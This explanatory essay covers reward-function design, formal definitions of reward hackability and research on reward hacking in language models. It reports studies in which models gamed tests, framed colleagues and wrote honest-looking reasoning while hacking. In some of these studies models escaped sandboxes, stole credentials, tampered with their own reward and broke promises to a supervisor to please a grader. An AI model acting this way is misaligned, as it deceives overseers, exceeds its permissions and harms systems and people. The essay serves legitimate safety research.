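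In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes argues that in training, a penalty for lying and stealing "looks the same as" a penalty for getting caught. He expects a capable system to learn to avoid getting caught, and eventually to scheme, pretending to cooperate while looking for opportunities to escape control. He applies this argument to every reward that depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, which includes almost every reward function in the research literature.

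Byrnes suggests studying rewards that also depend on what happens inside the system. He thinks human social drives work like this, since people feel pride just by imagining how they look to a friend. In the theorem, this would mean adding readings of the robot's internal activity to the designer's observations, so that an honest robot and a deceptive one might no longer look alike. The readings would have to be accurate, though, and a robot that could alter them would have the same reason to alter them as it had to use the rug. Byrnes's forecast is an argument about future systems, and it depends on whether training rewards undetected misbehaviour often enough for a general habit to form.

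### From preference to specified reward

Suppose a reward does represent the intended goal. Researchers call this the true reward. Designers usually specify a different one, because they simplify, forget something or learn the reward from limited data. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns more of the specified reward by doing worse at the intended goal.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* turns this into a definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

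J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, increasing the specified reward can never reduce the true one. The paper's example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean.

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Specified reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes, by cleaning the attic instead of both other rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
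| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes, by cleaning the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen |

Leaving things out of the specified reward is safe here as long as everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing left in. This holds only if the robot never randomises. In the first row, a policy that cleans just the attic gets a specified reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time gets a specified reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

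"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, in any finite environment, if two rewards are unhackable across all policies, including randomised ones, then either they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

A policy's value is a weighted sum of its action frequencies, so we can picture policies as points on a map and each reward as a tilted board above it. If two boards tilt in different directions, then from any point in the middle of the map some step goes up on one board and down on the other. No such step exists if one board is flat or if both tilt in the same direction, in which case the two rewards rank policies identically. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not rule out these steps, because those sets still leave room to step in every direction. Considering only a finite list of policies can rule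 them out, since the steps between listed policies may all avoid the directions in which one board rises and the other falls.

The paper concludes that a reward for a narrow task is bound to be hackable relative to a reward for everything people value. This follows from the paper's definition of hackability, which is very strict. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the only mismatch involves a policy that a dishwashing robot would never discover, such as neglecting the dishes and solving climate change. The definition also ignores the size of the loss. The paper acknowledges both points and notes that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". It proposes ignoring small losses, or weighting each mismatch by the chance that training will find it.

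*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a positive result by comparing only two policies, the best policy under a reward corrected with human feedback and a reference policy. Under the paper's assumptions, the corrected reward and the true reward are unhackable on that pair, so if the first policy earns more corrected reward than the reference policy, it does not earn less true reward. The result does not cover other policies that training might produce.

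### Reward hacking in language models

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two sources of reward hacking. Sometimes the reward is wrong, and designers must change it. In other cases the reward is reasonable but the environment has a loophole that they must close. The paper calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together. For example, in programming tasks, a reward for passing tests seems sensible until a model finds a way to pass them without solving the problem.

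In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on programming-contest problems with three such loopholes. One was to exit with a success code before the tests could run. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them under most training settings.

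The researchers then looked for bad behaviour outside the contest problems. In the four runs with the worst examples, the models misbehaved an average of 4.0 to 6.4 per cent of the time across six tests. On a test of whether they would frame a colleague, the rate ranged from 4 to 27 per cent. In a second version, the models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents. In one run, the model then framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time, but two of the four models never learned to hack.

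These wider effects were inconsistent. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, the largest model's misbehaviour score fell. In two models, the documents alone raised the score before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't explain the whole effect. Golechha and colleagues also found a drawback to the penalty for moving away from a reference model. With the penalty, models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

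In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to hack showed some misaligned behaviour but scored 0 per cent on the main misalignment test.

The most serious effects appeared in a larger experiment at Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be hackable. They wanted to approximate a real training run in which nobody had worked to prevent hacking. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint they started from never made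 an unauthorised attack.

But the same model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no way to earn reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. They tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents attacked real computer systems.

The experiment shows that flawed rewards can have effects far beyond the tasks that contain the flaw. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the team chose environments it knew to be hackable. The British results suggest that the effects depend heavily on the model and the training. Hacking also occurs in released models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by METR, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6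 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

### From reward to learned aims

Even a perfect specified reward is only an input to training. Alexander Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people wrongly assume a trained agent will want reward. A simple learning rule shows what he means. After each run, the REINFORCE algorithm changes the program's adjustable numbers θ by

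θ ← θ + αG∇log π(a|s),

where α is a step size, G is the return and the last term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Suppose a robot chooses the kitchen or the hallway with equal probability, picks the kitchen and gets a reward of 1. With one adjustable number per room and a step size of 1, its probability of choosing the kitchen rises from 50 to 73 per cent. The reward has done its work by changing the program, and nothing in the program has to represent reward or aim at it.

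Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button produces reward. But training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to press it. A robot that cares about tidiness has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to care about something else.

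The usual reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded only when it reaches a red object, training favours robots that seek red objects just as much as robots that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. Some mathematical results guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent explores every possibility, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

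Turner describes how these algorithms work when he says that reward acts as a tool for shaping a program. He also predicts that reward will not become a trained agent's main aim, a claim that deserves less confidence. He later limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without a model of the world. He allowed that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because the tasks have reward in common. He also said he had not analysed systems that start as pretrained language models.

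Those exceptions cover much of today's AI training. Language models are trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which training a model on documents that discussed reward hacking, without demonstrating it, either increased or decreased how often the model hacked.

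Agents that plan with a learned estimate of value raise a different problem. According to Byrnes, continued training brings this estimate closer to the reward, including the reward's mistakes, so the agent learns to exploit them. Stopping the updates early prevents some of this exploitation but leaves the agent with aims that depend on the order in which it learned things. He says he has no neat solution.

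### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that aims for its grader's approval and one that aims for what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

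The opposing preference matters because, when the documents in early trials gave only one party's preference, models assumed that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to please the user.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task.

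| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Its good behaviour depended on what it had learned the grader would reward.

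The late checkpoint also followed the grader's preferences on harmless matters of coding style more often, on average across 14 coding evaluations. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, but a similar experiment with Kimi K2.5 had a much smaller effect.

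This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to its grader. It mainly covers coding tasks and checkpoints without safety training, and the researchers cannot rule out that another feature of the documents influenced the models.

It is less clear whether the results refute Turner. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In the promise test, the late checkpoint could finish the task and please the grader with the same action. Another case fits the definition more closely. A user asked for an odd number, stray data in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But the researchers picked that transcript as an illustration. Their measure also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its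 own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

Reward hacking alone would not refute Turner either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, notes that a model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering reward at all. Turner's account of how training works is compatible with all these findings, because rewarding a model for thinking about its grader should strengthen that kind of thinking. But his prediction that reward will remain a minor motive looks much weaker for language models that train on many graded tasks.

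### Why representability still matters

The representation theorems are still useful to a designer, mainly because they show, before any training, that no reward can express certain goals. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its operator will accept a slightly higher risk of injury for a large enough saving in time, an engineer can look for the right penalty. If the operator instead wants a limit on the fleet's average risk, the goal can break the independence axiom. An engineer who doesn't know this might spend months adjusting a penalty when the taxi needs a constrained method.

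The theorems also give conditions under which the true reward assumed in safety proofs exists. The definition of hackability compares a specified reward with a true one, as do the bounds on how much harm a small error in the reward can do. Neither comparison is possible unless some reward represents the intended goal. The Markov Reward Theorem shows that such a reward exists if the designer's preferences satisfy the five axioms, and that it is unique up to scale. Two engineers who check the same system against those preferences are therefore checking it against the same standard.

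Such proofs assume that the designer has nearly the right reward and that the system maximises it. These assumptions failed when models exploited faulty tests or tried to satisfy the grader instead of the user, so one can object that the proofs offer false comfort. But the assumptions in a proof are explicit, so people can test them one at a time. Højmark and colleagues did this when they changed a model's beliefs about its grader and checked whether it kept its promise.
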